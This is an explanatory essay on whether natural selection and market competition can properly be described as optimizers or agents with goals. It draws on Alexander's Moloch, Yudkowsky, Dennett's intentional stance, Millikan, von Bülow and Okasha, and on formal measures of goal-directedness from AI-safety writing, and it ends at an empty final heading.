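# Whether Blind Selection Processes Can Be Treated as Optimizers with Goals

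## What it means to say that competition wants something

People often describe evolution, markets and arms races as if each were a single agent that wants something. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) imagines a garment business owner who sells clothes at a minimal profit and would like to pay the sewing workers more. Higher pay means higher prices, so customers move to cheaper rivals and the owner goes bankrupt. Eventually only firms that hold wages down remain. Saying that competition wants low wages adds a claim to this account of which firms survive. If competition really wanted low wages, we would expect it to find another way to keep them low whenever a law or a strike blocked the usual one. Whether anything in the garment trade behaves like that is an empirical question, and the same question arises about natural selection.

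### Selection in nature and in markets

In a selection process, some variants persist or spread more than others because of their properties, whether or not anyone chooses them. Natural selection is the best understood example. Organisms of a species differ (variation), offspring tend to resemble their parents (heredity), and some variants leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). Darwin, in *On the Origin of Species by Means of Natural Selection*, reasoned from what breeders already knew, which was that slight differences constantly appear in domestic animals and plants and tend strongly to be inherited. Breeders use both facts deliberately. There is no breeder in the wild, but variants that survive and reproduce more often still make up a larger share of the next generation.

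An equation by the population geneticist George Price gives the arithmetic. The AI researcher and essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, writes it in its simplest form:

change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

Fitness here means a type's expected rate of reproduction or growth relative to its competitors. Suppose that half of all shirts come from low-wage firms, and that over a year those firms grow to 1.1 times their former size, relative to the industry average, while the others shrink to 0.9. If a low-wage firm scores 1 and any other firm scores 0, the covariance between score and fitness is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, so the low-wage share rises from 50 to 55 percent. The calculation doesn't include anyone's wishes or anything that will happen later. Because fitness is relative, a trait that helps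 every competitor equally does not spread. Yudkowsky's example is a gene that saves its whole species from extinction. Carriers and non-carriers benefit alike, so the gene becomes no more common, even though an agent that wanted the species to survive would have favoured it.

Firms fit this scheme only in part. They compete for limited resources, sometimes die and occasionally spin off new firms, but Yudkowsky doubts that the new firms resemble their parents closely enough for selection to accumulate. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million bases per generation, which leaves time for a gene with a 3 percent advantage to spread through a population over 768 generations and for a second gene to build on it. Much of a company's character depends on its senior people, whom a new firm cannot copy. If the resemblance fades after four generations, at most four generations of selection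 can accumulate. Yudkowsky compares the selection that remains to what happens with stars. Those that burn out early are missing from the night sky, but the survivors do not pass on their longevity, so astronomers don't expect stars to contain complex organs that prolong their lives. On this view, a company's complex features come mostly from the people who designed them, and bankruptcy explains only a little.

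A commenter under the post fairly replied that selection can have large practical effects without building anything complex. A single round is enough if the trait that matters already exists, even in one rare variant. Low wages are a simple trait of this kind. Another commenter noted that firms can also copy a successful rival's methods without being its offspring. So Yudkowsky's argument counts heavily against the idea that competition designs companies as evolution designs eyes, but it hardly weakens the claim that competition eliminates expensive ones.

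Markets also differ from nature in how blind their selection is. A selection process is blind if nothing in it represents future outcomes and variants do not arise because they would help. Mutation meets this condition, but a wage cut usually does not, because an owner makes it hoping to stay in business. *The selfish machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the difference as a matter of degree. The biologist Richard Lewontin's standard conditions for natural selection do not specify what causes some variants to reproduce more than others, so guided selection can satisfy them too. Some cases are marginal, such as empires, which conquer their neighbours but have no clear offspring. Market competition is probably marginal too, because bankruptcies can happen without a planner even though people plan the experiments that lead to them.

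### Two gods

Alexander's Moloch is the best-known personification of competition. The name comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch, an ancient god to whom parents sacrificed children, stands for the prisons, factories and armies of modern civilization. (*Moloch's bargain*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traces Ginsberg's idea to Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*.) Alexander reads the poem as answering the question of who keeps an arrangement going if everybody hates it.

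He answers with fourteen examples. In one, rats colonize an island rich in food and have leisure to make art. Their numbers grow until the island can feed no more. A sect of rats then gives up art to spend the time foraging, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, until no rat makes art. In another, countries buy missiles that sit unused, because a country that stopped buying them would risk invasion. The common pattern is that rivals compete over one thing, and one of them finds a way to gain an advantage by giving up something else of value. The others do the same or disappear. The rivals end up in about the same relative positions as before, and everybody is worse off.

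Alexander says nobody should take the demon literally. He writes that imagining the system as an agent is useful because it shows how far the system is from being one. He also warns against looking for a villain. Saying that competition forces down wages is different from saying that capitalists are greedy, because a kind owner in a harsh enough market faces the same choice as a greedy one. Some of the political writers he answers proposed that societies should submit to the pressures of competition and prosper. He replies that any good those pressures have brought was accidental, and that the next round of competition may just as easily destroy the people who submitted.

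Alexander also thinks that several things keep competition from stripping everything away at once. Spare resources and physical limits slow it down. In some markets, rivals win by giving people what they want. A coffee plantation that ruined its coffee would lose its customers, though it may well use a pesticide that harms them if they never find out. People can also make agreements and enforce them. Alexander expects technology to weaken most of these limits, but later critics have disputed this forecast.

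Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" is an unsafe guide to what competition is, for two reasons. First, it uses the name Moloch for several different mechanisms. Alexander borrows the idea of a dystopia without a dictator from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and imagines a country where every citizen must take electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses. Everyone hates the rule but obeys it out of fear of the others. Mutual threats keep the rule in place without any selection, since no variant spreads at the expense of another. Second, the essay's warning that the system isn't really an agent fades as the essay goes on. Near the climax, Alexander calls competition and optimization "blind idiotic processes" and adds in the same sentence that "they fully intend" to leave humanity nothing, though a blind process can't intend anything. This is harmless as rhetoric,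 but a reader who remembers only the intention will expect cunning where there is none. The name has also spread well beyond the essay, and a guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking describes it as a popular synonym for badly aligned incentives.

*An Alien God* (Yudkowsky, 2007) starts from the appearance of design in nature. Foxes seem well made for catching rabbits, and rabbits seem well made for escaping foxes. An engineer designing a toaster would not include one part to bring electricity to the coils and another to keep it away, so a single designer of both animals would be working against itself. The explanation is that foxes and rabbits evolve separately. Fox genes become more or less common among foxes, and rabbit genes among rabbits, so there are as many evolutions as there are breeding populations. *Evolution as alien god*, a short companion text on the forum LessWrong, makes the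 same point by describing a god who divides its attention between rabbits and wolves and works at cross-purposes in them. Both texts liken evolution to Azathoth, the mindless "blind idiot God" of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.

The comparison is meant to correct how people imagine evolution. According to the companion text, people who can recite that evolution has no mind still tend to picture a helpful spirit that improves species. Telling them to stop does not work, so they may as well picture the spirit that the evidence would support, one that needs a million years for a new design and lets old elephants starve when their last teeth wear out. *An Alien God* uses the elephants to illustrate a particular error. A painless death would not reduce the spread of an elephant's genes, since the animal will have no more young, and a human negotiator would press that point and probably win,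 but there is nobody to negotiate with. Yudkowsky thinks amateur biologists go wrong in this way. They first think of a feature they would like an animal to have, then find a reason why it would help reproduction, and so predict kindnesses and conveniences that never evolved. He quotes the biologist George Williams on people who suppose that rattlesnakes have rattles for the benefit of whoever might step on them.

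Both writers, when they want to be exact, drop the gods and talk about water running downhill. But their god metaphors have opposite effects. Alexander gives many separate processes one name, which may suggest to readers that one thing is behind them all. Yudkowsky uses his god to separate what looks like a single designer into many processes.

### The process and its products

Much confusion about goals comes from failing to distinguish a selection process from what it produces. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) summarizes the standard view that Darwinism rules out evolution itself being directed at a goal, but is compatible with goal-directed behaviour in the organisms it produces. For example, a salmon may seek its native stream even though evolution did not aim to produce salmon.

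Selection can also favour one thing while the creatures it shapes pursue many others. Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* gives the example of the human taste for sugar and fat. When calories were scarce, ancestors who liked them left more descendants, so the liking became universal. It persists where calories are plentiful and overeating does harm, and people do not choose each food by its effect on how many descendants they will have. His *Thou Art Godshatter* adds the example of contraception, which an animal that aimed at reproduction would be unlikely to have invented.

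The same separation holds in markets. An owner can pursue profit in a market that has no goal, and a market can favour low-cost firms whose owners never thought about costs and were lucky in their location. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on the website gwern.net, describes both biology and markets as having two levels. The outer process, death or bankruptcy, is slow and wasteful. It constrains a faster inner learner, such as a brain or a management team, which may be learning the wrong lesson. So when a firm responds cleverly to a new tax, people inside the firm normally worked out the response, and it is a mistake to credit competition for it.

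### Four readings and how to tell them apart

"Competition wants low wages" can mean at least four things, each of which commits the speaker to more than the last.

The claim that competition "wants" low wages may be a figure of speech. In that case, the speaker means that firms paying low wages survive more often, and would withdraw the word "wants" if anyone objected.

Saying that competition wants something may be an as-if device for prediction. The speaker finds that asking "what would a ruthless cost-cutter do here?" gives good forecasts, without believing that competition has wishes. Biologists routinely talk about organisms this way. Okasha's example is the explanation that female rats kill malformed pups because they know the pups will die and do not want to waste resources on them. He asks whether such talk is literally true, a human bias, or a useful heuristic. Philosophers disagree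 about how useful it is. Peter Godfrey-Smith called the habit "Darwinian paranoia". *Agential thinking* recounts that Daniel Dennett, the best-known defender of such language, replied that the phrase was brilliant propaganda with little argument behind it. But biologists usually apply the device only to organisms, genes or groups. *Concepts of agency in biology*, a summary of Okasha's later work, notes that they do not typically extend it to the evolutionary process itself. Someone who says that evolution or competition wants something is making that extension.

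On a stronger reading, competition is an optimizer, a system that reliably moves its surroundings or itself toward a small set of outcomes from many starting points. An optimizer need not plan. *Stupidity of Evolution*, by Nesov, Yudkowsky and Grognor, describes natural selection as an optimizer that arose by accident and has no brain, and calls it remarkable that it works at all.

On the strongest reading, "competition wants something" means that competition is an agent with a goal. An agent represents its situation and chooses actions for their expected effects, and it has a goal if it changes its methods when circumstances change. Okasha argues that if goal-directedness is a real feature of the world, its most likely sign is an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. Behaviour alone is consistent with too many possible goals.

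To choose between the readings, we can test what each predicts that the weaker one does not. The past survival of low-wage firms cannot settle the choice, because all four readings predict it. Anthony Dickinson's test in animal psychology, which Okasha describes, is a good model. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then conditions it to find the food unattractive. A rat that presses out of habit carries on, while a rat that presses for the sake of the food should stop. Before the food is made unattractive, the two rats behave alike. Tests can also show that behavior is simpler than it looks. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and seem to plan the route in advance, but experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

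Suppose a government sets a minimum wage for garment workers and enforces it. If "competition wants low costs" is only a figure of speech, it leads us to expect only that firms which cannot pay the wage will close. If it means that the trade behaves as if it wanted low costs, we should also expect savings elsewhere, in rent, fabric or safety. This may often be right, since owners are looking for savings. If the trade is an optimizer, costs should settle in the same narrow range whatever mix of firms it started with, and return there after a disturbance. An agent that wanted low costs would also accept losses now to get the law repealed later, and it would not let half of its workshops pay for advertisements against the other half. Owners might form an association to fight the law, but then the association is the agent, and one can ask who its members are and what they decided.

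## Dennett's three stances and the case for Mother Nature

Dennett gave the standard defence of as-if talk about beliefs and wishes. He introduced it in *Intentional Systems* (1971) with the example of a chess-playing computer. An opponent can try to predict the computer's next move in three ways, which Dennett called stances.

A chess computer's opponent who takes the physical stance predicts its move by applying the laws of nature to the actual state of its circuits, without assuming anything about what the machine is for. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation, so in practice people reserve the physical stance for breakdowns. For example, someone who knows nothing about chess can predict that an unplugged computer will not reply.

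Someone taking the design stance ignores a system's physical details and predicts its behavior by assuming that each part performs its function. With a copy of a chess computer's program, they can work out its next move by following the instructions. Similarly, a typist expects a bell near the end of the line without knowing how the typewriter produces it. Such predictions fail if a part malfunctions.

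The best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to follow in this way. The opponent's best hope was the intentional stance, which means attributing goals (such as checkmate) and information (such as the position of the pieces) to the machine, and asking what the most rational move would be. This requires no knowledge of the program or the physics, but it does require a stronger assumption, that the machine is well designed for winning as well as in working order. If the program's design has a flaw, the prediction can fail even though every part works.

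Dennett claimed that we can predict the computer by ascribing beliefs to it, not that it really has them. He also claimed that one person can switch stances without contradiction, treating the machine as a rival during the game and as a piece of wiring when repairing it. The intentional stance should be useful when we have reason to think a thing is well designed and no practical way to predict it otherwise. For living things, natural selection provided that reason. If we found creatures on a distant planet and knew that they had evolved, we could work out what they needed and what threatened them, and predict that they would mostly act sensibly. He wrote that evolution must do its job over the long run, a guarantee he no longer offered twenty-two years later.

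### Real patterns

If a stance is only a way of getting predictions, are the beliefs it attributes real? Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, took a position between full realism and treating beliefs as convenient fictions. His example was a picture of 900 black and white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars, a much shorter message is enough: each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on. The message can list a few stray dots as exceptions and still be shorter. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so nine strays add about 90 bits. With enough noise, listing the exceptions makes the message as long as the full list. Dennett's rule is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it.

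In his view, beliefs and desires easily meet this standard. We can predict that a man will duck when somebody throws a brick at him, and nobody could get that prediction by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals through his nerves. Dennett's most extreme example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each tick according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. About ten trillion cells could be arranged into a working computer that plays chess. An observer who recognised it as a chess player could work out its likely next move in his head, at some risk of error, instead of applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

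Two people may also find different patterns in the same data and both be right. Dennett imagines that Jones bets on a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer, and both get rich. So good forecasts alone don't show that natural selection is worth describing as a believer, because a plainer description might forecast equally well. In *Natural Selection and Dennett’s Stances*, von Bülow (2014) gives the example of an oxygen atom that is eager to complete its electron shell and therefore seizes two hydrogen atoms. The intentional stance is gratuitous here, since a chemist who leaves out the eagerness predicts just as much. Anyone who wants to treat selection as an agent has to show that we would miss something by not doing so.

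### The broken wing

A shorebird that nests on the ground may pretend to be hurt when it sees a predator. It drags a spread wing and flutters slowly away, as Stanford University's *Distraction Displays* describes. The Purple Sandpiper instead imitates a rodent, squealing and dodging with its feathers raised like fur. Either display can lead the predator away from the chicks.

Dennett (1983), in *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology*, wrote out the reasoning behind the broken-wing display as if the bird were thinking it through. The chicks cannot defend themselves, and the predator will soon find them unless something distracts it. It would chase an adult bird if it thought it had a good chance of catching one, and it would think so if it saw a bird that couldn't fly. So the bird should feign a broken wing. The reasoning is sound, but on Dennett's account neither the bird nor its ancestors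 ever went through it. He asked who did recognise the reason, if not Mother Nature, and immediately added that this meant "nobody".

Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale. The Economist's *How humans became intelligent* defines the term as a rationale that is implicit in a creature's design but not represented in its mind. Von Bülow breaks the bird's rationale into facts about what helps what. Losing chicks lowers a bird's reproductive success, leading the predator away saves them, looking like easy prey leads it away, and a feigned injury looks like easy prey. Such facts hold whether or not anybody knows them, just as boiling water killed germs before anyone had heard of germs. Where they held, birds that put on a slightly more convincing show raised more chicks. The rationale does not explain how the first displays began, which biologists still dispute.

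Dennett also brought in Mother Nature to explain where minds get their content. An animal that snaps at flies may occasionally snap at a piece of windblown bark. It may have mistaken the bark for a fly, or it may only have believed that something small and dark was there. Dennett held that we need facts about what evolution favoured to decide between these, and that our own beliefs likewise get their content from the purposes of natural selection. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, replied that we can watch what the animal does elsewhere. If it also catches flies in other ways, and passes up every other chance to eat bark, then it was after flies and made a mistake. Bennett's argument is the stronger one, because a process without purposes can produce creatures that have them, and people ascribed beliefs and errors to one another for centuries before anyone thought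 of evolution.

### Engineers and filters

In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) answered both Bennett and Jon Ringen, another philosopher who had commented on his work at the same time. Ringen thought Dennett had to choose between explaining purposes away as the results of a mechanism and accepting them as real and irreducible, but Dennett refused to choose.

Dennett's argument begins with Ringen's idea that a system with real purposes would respond appropriately to new circumstances on principle, not because it happened to have the right habit. His first premise is that no such system exists. People make mistakes and overlook things, so they only approximate this ideal, as real bearings approximate a frictionless one.

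He then grants that natural selection also falls short of the ideal. Selection "can only filter". If a suitable variant arises, it will spread, but mutation is blind, so nothing guarantees a good outcome, let alone the best one. Ringen had discussed snails with a castrating parasite and expected the optimal response to evolve. Dennett answers that it might not. The snails may die out and take the parasites with them, or the two may go on indefinitely.

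Dennett's next premise is that engineers vary in how well they understand what they are doing, which is the ability people usually think separates them from natural selection. Some are dull and stick to their habits, and they will adopt a good solution if it occurs to them, though it may never do so. Others have brilliant insights into why one design is better than another. Nobody can say how sensitive to reasons a system must be before its purposes count as real, so Dennett infers that engineers and natural selection differ only in degree and that one kind of explanation covers both. He thinks biology and psychology look different because evolution takes so much longer and because people forget how heavily both fields idealise.

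The premises are plausible, but they don't establish the conclusion, because two things can fall short of the same ideal without being much alike. A cheap smoke alarm and a brick both fail to be a perfect smoke alarm. Dennett could answer that treating the brick as an alarm predicts nothing, but then his case depends on what we can predict about selection by taking the intentional stance, and the scale from dull to brilliant engineers adds nothing to it. He has also conceded a difference that does not look like one of degree. Even a dull engineer who is asked for a bridge will propose bridges, while mutations have no such connection to the problem an animal faces.

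Bennett had suggested drawing the line with what he called the unity condition. We may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if this unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A sea creature that waves its tentacles whenever it senses a certain chemical does not qualify, because a single mechanism covers every case. An animal does qualify if it runs, climbs or kills to get food, on the evidence of various smells and sounds. Dennett objected that one theorist will see a unifying concept where another sees an inflated name for a list of reflexes.

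Applying the unity condition to natural selection gives a mixed result. Shells, eyes and feigned injuries have little in common except that they helped their owners to reproduce, so reproductive success does unite them. Bennett himself found it coherent to talk of Mother Nature's plans. But this supports attributing at most something like a desire to natural selection, and beliefs play no role in the explanation.

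### Purposes without beliefs

In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan agrees with Dennett that natural selection is important for understanding minds, but she thinks he has the stances in the wrong order. Dennett holds that we ultimately interpret all design, human or natural, through the intentional stance. Millikan takes the design stance to be more basic because she thinks intentional predictions rely on assumptions about design. She argues that an animal's past rational behaviour gives us no reason to expect more unless we assume something about where the behaviour comes from. She compares this to seeing one corner of a sheet of paper, where the ink marks resemble a few streets in Stockholm. It would be odd to infer that the rest of the sheet resembles the rest of Stockholm unless we thought somebody had drawn a map. Likewise, a few sensible actions are evidence of further ones only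 if we suppose that selection shaped the animal to be rational.

Dennett called the intentional stance a limiting case of the design stance, in which the only assumption is that the design is optimal. Millikan replies that a good design need not be a rational one. Growing a shell and pulling in its head when in danger serves a tortoise very well, and tortoises have outlasted nearly every other animal of their size. But tortoises aren't clever, and get by with a few simple tricks. Cleverer animals can respond to the same stimulus differently depending on the wider situation, and can use a single belief in many different decisions.

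When people reason, their beliefs combine to yield new ones, and nothing in natural selection resembles this. We can always describe a biological fact as if nature had reasoned, for example by saying that nature wanted a creature to see, believed that a lens would enable it to see, and so made a lens. But that supposed belief never combines with another to yield a third. Millikan still keeps the language of function, and thinks that biologists would miss most of the important patterns in living things without it. A trait's function may be unclear, as with the peacock's tail, which is an awkward compromise between flying and attracting a mate. But uncertainty about the tail doesn't extend to other traits, and biologists can find out what an eye is for without interpreting nature as a whole.

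### The selection stance

Millikan's functions belong to organisms and their parts. Von Bülow asks whether selection itself has beliefs or a function. He considers one population at a time, which avoids the problem of the foxes and rabbits. To give Dennett the best chance, he spells out what Mother Nature's beliefs would have to be. In one population she "believes" that good eyesight aids survival, and in another, which lives in dark caves, that eyes waste resources. She could hold the first belief only in the sense that better-sighted animals live longer on average. For her to hold it falsely, good eyesight would have to make no difference to survival, or reduce it, and the better-sighted animals would have to live longer by luck.

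Luck can determine whether a few animals survive and reproduce. It is very unlikely to favour the same trait in large numbers of animals over many generations, and if it appeared to, biologists would look for a benefit or cost they had overlooked. So we never need to explain a lasting result of selection by saying that Mother Nature was wrong about what helps. We can always replace "she believes that eyesight helps" with "eyesight helps" without losing anything. Bennett had made the general point in a footnote, where he said that if a thing can be neither wrong nor ignorant, saying that it believes a claim adds nothing to saying that the claim is true.

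Von Bülow does understate the role of chance. A new mutation usually starts in a single carrier, and chance eliminates most new mutations, including helpful ones. But this is no reason to attribute beliefs to selection, because bad luck in one generation gives no reason to expect more in the next, whereas a mistaken person acts on the mistake consistently. The human taste for sugar is a better candidate for a false belief, since people crave sugar as if calories were still scarce. But the error is in people, not in selection, which keeps no separate record of the old conditions. Once food is plentiful, any differences in how many children people have will reflect the new conditions.

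Von Bülow argues against attributing a function to selection by comparing it with a hammer. An archaeologist who digs up the head can infer the shape of the handle's end from the hole, because the two once fitted together. Von Bülow sees no way to reason like this from one part of natural selection to another. The process is slow and wasteful, and it tests even the worst variants on living animals. The only ground for saying that its function is to improve reproduction is that it does improve it. By that standard, anything with a regular effect has a function, so the function of a river would be to carry mud to the sea.

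The immune system, which he also discusses, works by selection too. The body generates antibodies at random and selects those that react strongly to an infection. Unlike natural selection, immune systems evolved because they protected the animals that had them, so it makes sense to say what an immune system is for and to notice when it malfunctions.

Von Bülow proposes a selection stance, which lies between the physical stance and the design stance. Someone who takes it assumes that a process persistently filters a varied set of things for some quality, and that the quality increases in the long run. The process needs no chooser or well-designed machinery. In evolution, the quality is success at reproducing compared with the rest of the population, and other qualities matter as far as they contribute to it. The process doesn't need a supply of new variants, but without one the filtering stops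 when only the best of the original types remain.

Von Bülow believes that the selection stance loses no predictions, but that a biologist must still take the design stance, and sometimes the intentional stance, toward organisms to find out which traits help them reproduce. Nobody could explain the broken-wing display without knowing that predators want food and go for prey that looks easy to catch. Given that knowledge, someone using the selection stance would expect such displays where parents can't defend their chicks, and would expect them to decline on an island without predators if performing them had any drawback. Talk of Mother Nature leads to the same expectations.

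Treating Mother Nature as an agent adds predictions to those of the selection stance only if we take her beliefs and desires seriously. If predators learned to ignore injured birds and search for the nest, an agent who wanted the chicks to survive would look for another way to protect them. Under natural selection, nothing changes until a helpful variant appears. The predictions that the selection stance gives up are therefore false.

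The selection stance also has weaknesses. Its assumption of long-run progress fails for Dennett's snails if they die out before a resistant variant appears. Von Bülow calls his arguments persuasive at best, and admits that he hasn't worked out a formal framework and is unsure whether he has described a stance or just a very abstract theory. He also suggests that the stance may cover the growth of entropy in physics, where likelier arrangements of particles replace less likely ones. If it does, we learn little about how sophisticated a process's results will be by showing that the stance fits it. Jones got rich with the cruder pattern, and Mother Nature may likewise remain the quicker way for a biologist to come up with hypotheses.

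### Two kinds of agential thinking

Millikan and von Bülow object to treating selection as a thinker, but not to treating a clever animal as one. Okasha separates these uses by distinguishing two types of agential thinking, his term for describing evolution in the language of agents and goals. In a review that shares the title of Okasha's 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson illustrates type 1 with a cactus. Biologists treat the cactus as an agent that aims to survive and grows spines as a strategy against animals that would eat it. Type 2 treats natural selection itself as the agent that chose spines for the cactus. Okasha thinks type 1 is often justified and type 2 tends to cause confusion.

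Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees. Type 2 thinking may help people learn the theory, but in Veit's view it has too often led them to imagine that selection is directed at a goal. Veit has published work with Dennett that applies the intentional stance, but he writes that Okasha made him fear that such stances sometimes mislead people about evolution. The question remains open, since the philosopher Hannah Rubin defended type 2 thinking in 2019.

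Okasha says type 1 thinking works when an organism has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single end. Not all traits evolved this way. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) prevent the plant from producing fertile pollen. Mitochondria are usually inherited through seeds, not pollen, so these genes can benefit even when the plant is harmed. Okasha concludes that male sterility can't be a goal of the plant, though we can regard it as a goal of the genes. Wilson objects that human agents often have internal conflicts too, and that we could just as well say the plant tolerates its sterility. If unity is a matter of degree, it is hard to say when we must stop treating the plant as one agent. The same plants are a problem for type 2 thinking, even within a single population, because Mother Nature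 would have to want them to produce pollen for the sake of most of their genes and also want them not to for the sake of the mitochondrial genes.

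## Formal tests for being an optimizer or an agent

If unity of purpose comes in degrees, a formal measure might show how much of it a plant or a market has. The simplest proposal is that an agent is anything whose behaviour maximizes some function, but everything meets this definition. Suppose a function equals 1 while a certain rock stays where it is on a beach, and 0 once it moves. The rock maximizes this function by staying put, so the definition counts it as an agent with that goal. If a wave rolls the rock into the sea, its behaviour maximizes another function, which equals 1 for exactly that path and 0 otherwise. This is the triviality objection, and it means that saying only that competition maximizes something is uninformative, because the same is true of everything. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that any proposed measure must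 exclude functions that merely copy the behaviour they are meant to explain.

Most of the formal tests come from AI safety researchers, who want to know when a program is pursuing a goal. The tests are easiest to compare on the same few cases: a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, a thermostat that turns a heater on when a room is colder than the set temperature and off when it is warmer, and a competitive market, such as the garment trade.

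The last case, with invented numbers, is a population of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic. A dish holds a million sensitive cells and one resistant cell, which has a pump that expels the drug. Every hour the drug halves the number of sensitive cells, while the resistant cells double. After ten hours there are about 977 sensitive cells and 1,024 resistant ones. After twenty hours there is about one sensitive cell left among about a million resistant ones. The population is back to about its original size and almost entirely resistant, although no cell changed its type. Suppose the pump also uses energy, so resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones when there is no drug.

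### Improbable outcomes

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) measures how small a target a process hits. This requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of counting them:

optimization power in bits = log₂(1 / share of outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one)

If lower positions are better and the ball settles in the lowest thousandth of the bowl's surface, its power is about 10 bits. For the bacteria, we rank resistance above sensitivity. A cell picked at random from the original dish has a one-in-a-million chance of being resistant, so picking a resistant one at the end counts as about 20 bits. But if we treat "resistant" and "sensitive" as two equally likely outcomes, the same result counts as 1 bit.

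The triviality objection applies again because the result depends on the choice of ranking. Any particular string of 30 coin flips has about a one in a billion chance of occurring. If outcomes are ranked by a preference for exactly the string that came up, the coin exerted 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky answers that positing a preference must shorten the whole description of what happens, including the description of the preference. This one doesn't, because writing down the string takes 30 bits. There must also be no simpler account that does as well, which rules out von Bülow's eager oxygen atom. Yudkowsky thinks talk of optimization is worthwhile when we can't predict a process's steps in detail but can predict a narrow final outcome. So someone who knows about gravity has no reason to call the ball an optimizer, however many bits it scores.

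*Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (Filan, 2018) criticizes a related idea, that a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity would be much lower without the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle much better than no cap, but it is only a rigid object that somebody designed. Yudkowsky's standard can deal with the cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description. Filan's second example, a liver, is harder for that standard to deal with. Without a liver, Filan would be dead and earning nothing, and it is hard to imagine the liver doing anything else that would raise Filan's bank balance much further. A liver is also too complicated to describe briefly, yet it clearly isn't optimizing anyone's bank balance. Similarly, cheap clothes may depend on competition even if competition isn't optimizing for them.

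Filan concluded that a definition should look at a system's internal workings, so that someone could tell whether a program optimizes by inspecting it before running it. In a later review of the post, Filan knew of no definition that achieved this. In the post, Filan calls evolution "sort of an optimisation process".

### Convergence despite disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system without having to identify which part does the optimizing. Such a system tends to move from any of a broad set of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. Billiard balls do not qualify, because nudging one changes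 where they all come to rest. A capped bottle of water does not qualify either, because the water only stays where it already was, and a molecule that gets out does not return. A rock on a beach fails for the same reason.

The ball in the bowl passes the test, but only weakly, because a barrier would stop it, whereas a robot trying to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree, increasing with the range of disturbances a system can overcome. The thermostat also passes if we count the room and the heater as part of the system.

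The bacteria pass the test while the drug is present. Any mixture that includes a resistant cell ends up almost entirely resistant, and if someone adds another million sensitive cells, the resistant share falls and then recovers. But a dish with no resistant cells dies out unless a mutation produces one in time. The garment trade passes if its costs return to the same narrow range after a disturbance. Economists can sometimes prove this by finding a potential function, a single quantity that always rises or always falls until the system settles.

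Calling selection an optimizer in Flint's sense is easy to justify, but it implies little, because the ball is one too. Flint suggests two further questions that distinguish the robot from the ball. The first is whether we can identify a part of the system that does the optimizing. In a room where a robot is moving a vase, that part is the robot, but a growing tree has no such part, and neither does the dish. The second is whether a microscopic change could give the system a new target and leave its abilities intact. For example, changing a few bits in the robot's memory can make it move the vase somewhere else.

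*A new definition of optimizer* uses this kind of redirection as its criterion. It excludes toasters but counts evolving systems as optimizers, because changing what reproduces successfully changes what evolves. Neither the bacteria nor the ball contains a stored goal that we could edit. We could redirect the bacteria by removing the drug, but that would change their surroundings, and we can redirect the ball just as easily by tilting the bowl.

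### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, accept that we can describe every physical system either as an agent with a goal or as a device that responds mechanically to its inputs. They ask which description predicts the behaviour better. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

probability of an agent = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over many possible goals, allowing for some mistakes, and D is its probability averaged over many mechanical rules. The averaging answers the triviality objection because a goal invented afterwards to fit the behaviour perfectly is one of a huge number of equally odd goals, so it has very little weight.

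They tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description made its path over a hundred million times more probable than the agent description did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description fit better by a factor of more than 900. The agent description also fit better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When the triangle followed the walls, a simple rule about turning when it faced a wall explained its path better, even though it seemed to be avoiding the walls on purpose.

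A falling stone is a device for a similar reason. Saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. Orseau and colleagues think a thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The bacteria are like the stone, because we can calculate their numbers for every hour from the rule that one type doubles while the other halves. If we say instead that the population wants to be resistant, we can't explain why it takes twenty hours, or why the bacteria die in a dish without a resistant cell.

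The result depends on what the observer knows. An observer who doesn't know the two growth rates may predict better by assuming the goal. In the garment trade, an observer might well prefer "costs fall by whatever route is open" because it is much shorter than a list of every owner's habits. But the best rival description probably treats each owner as an agent, and the formula compares only a single agent with a single device.

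The formula also doesn't show that anything inside the system represents a goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves. It only reacts to the board, but describing it as wanting to win is much simpler than listing its many numerical settings.

### Would it adapt?

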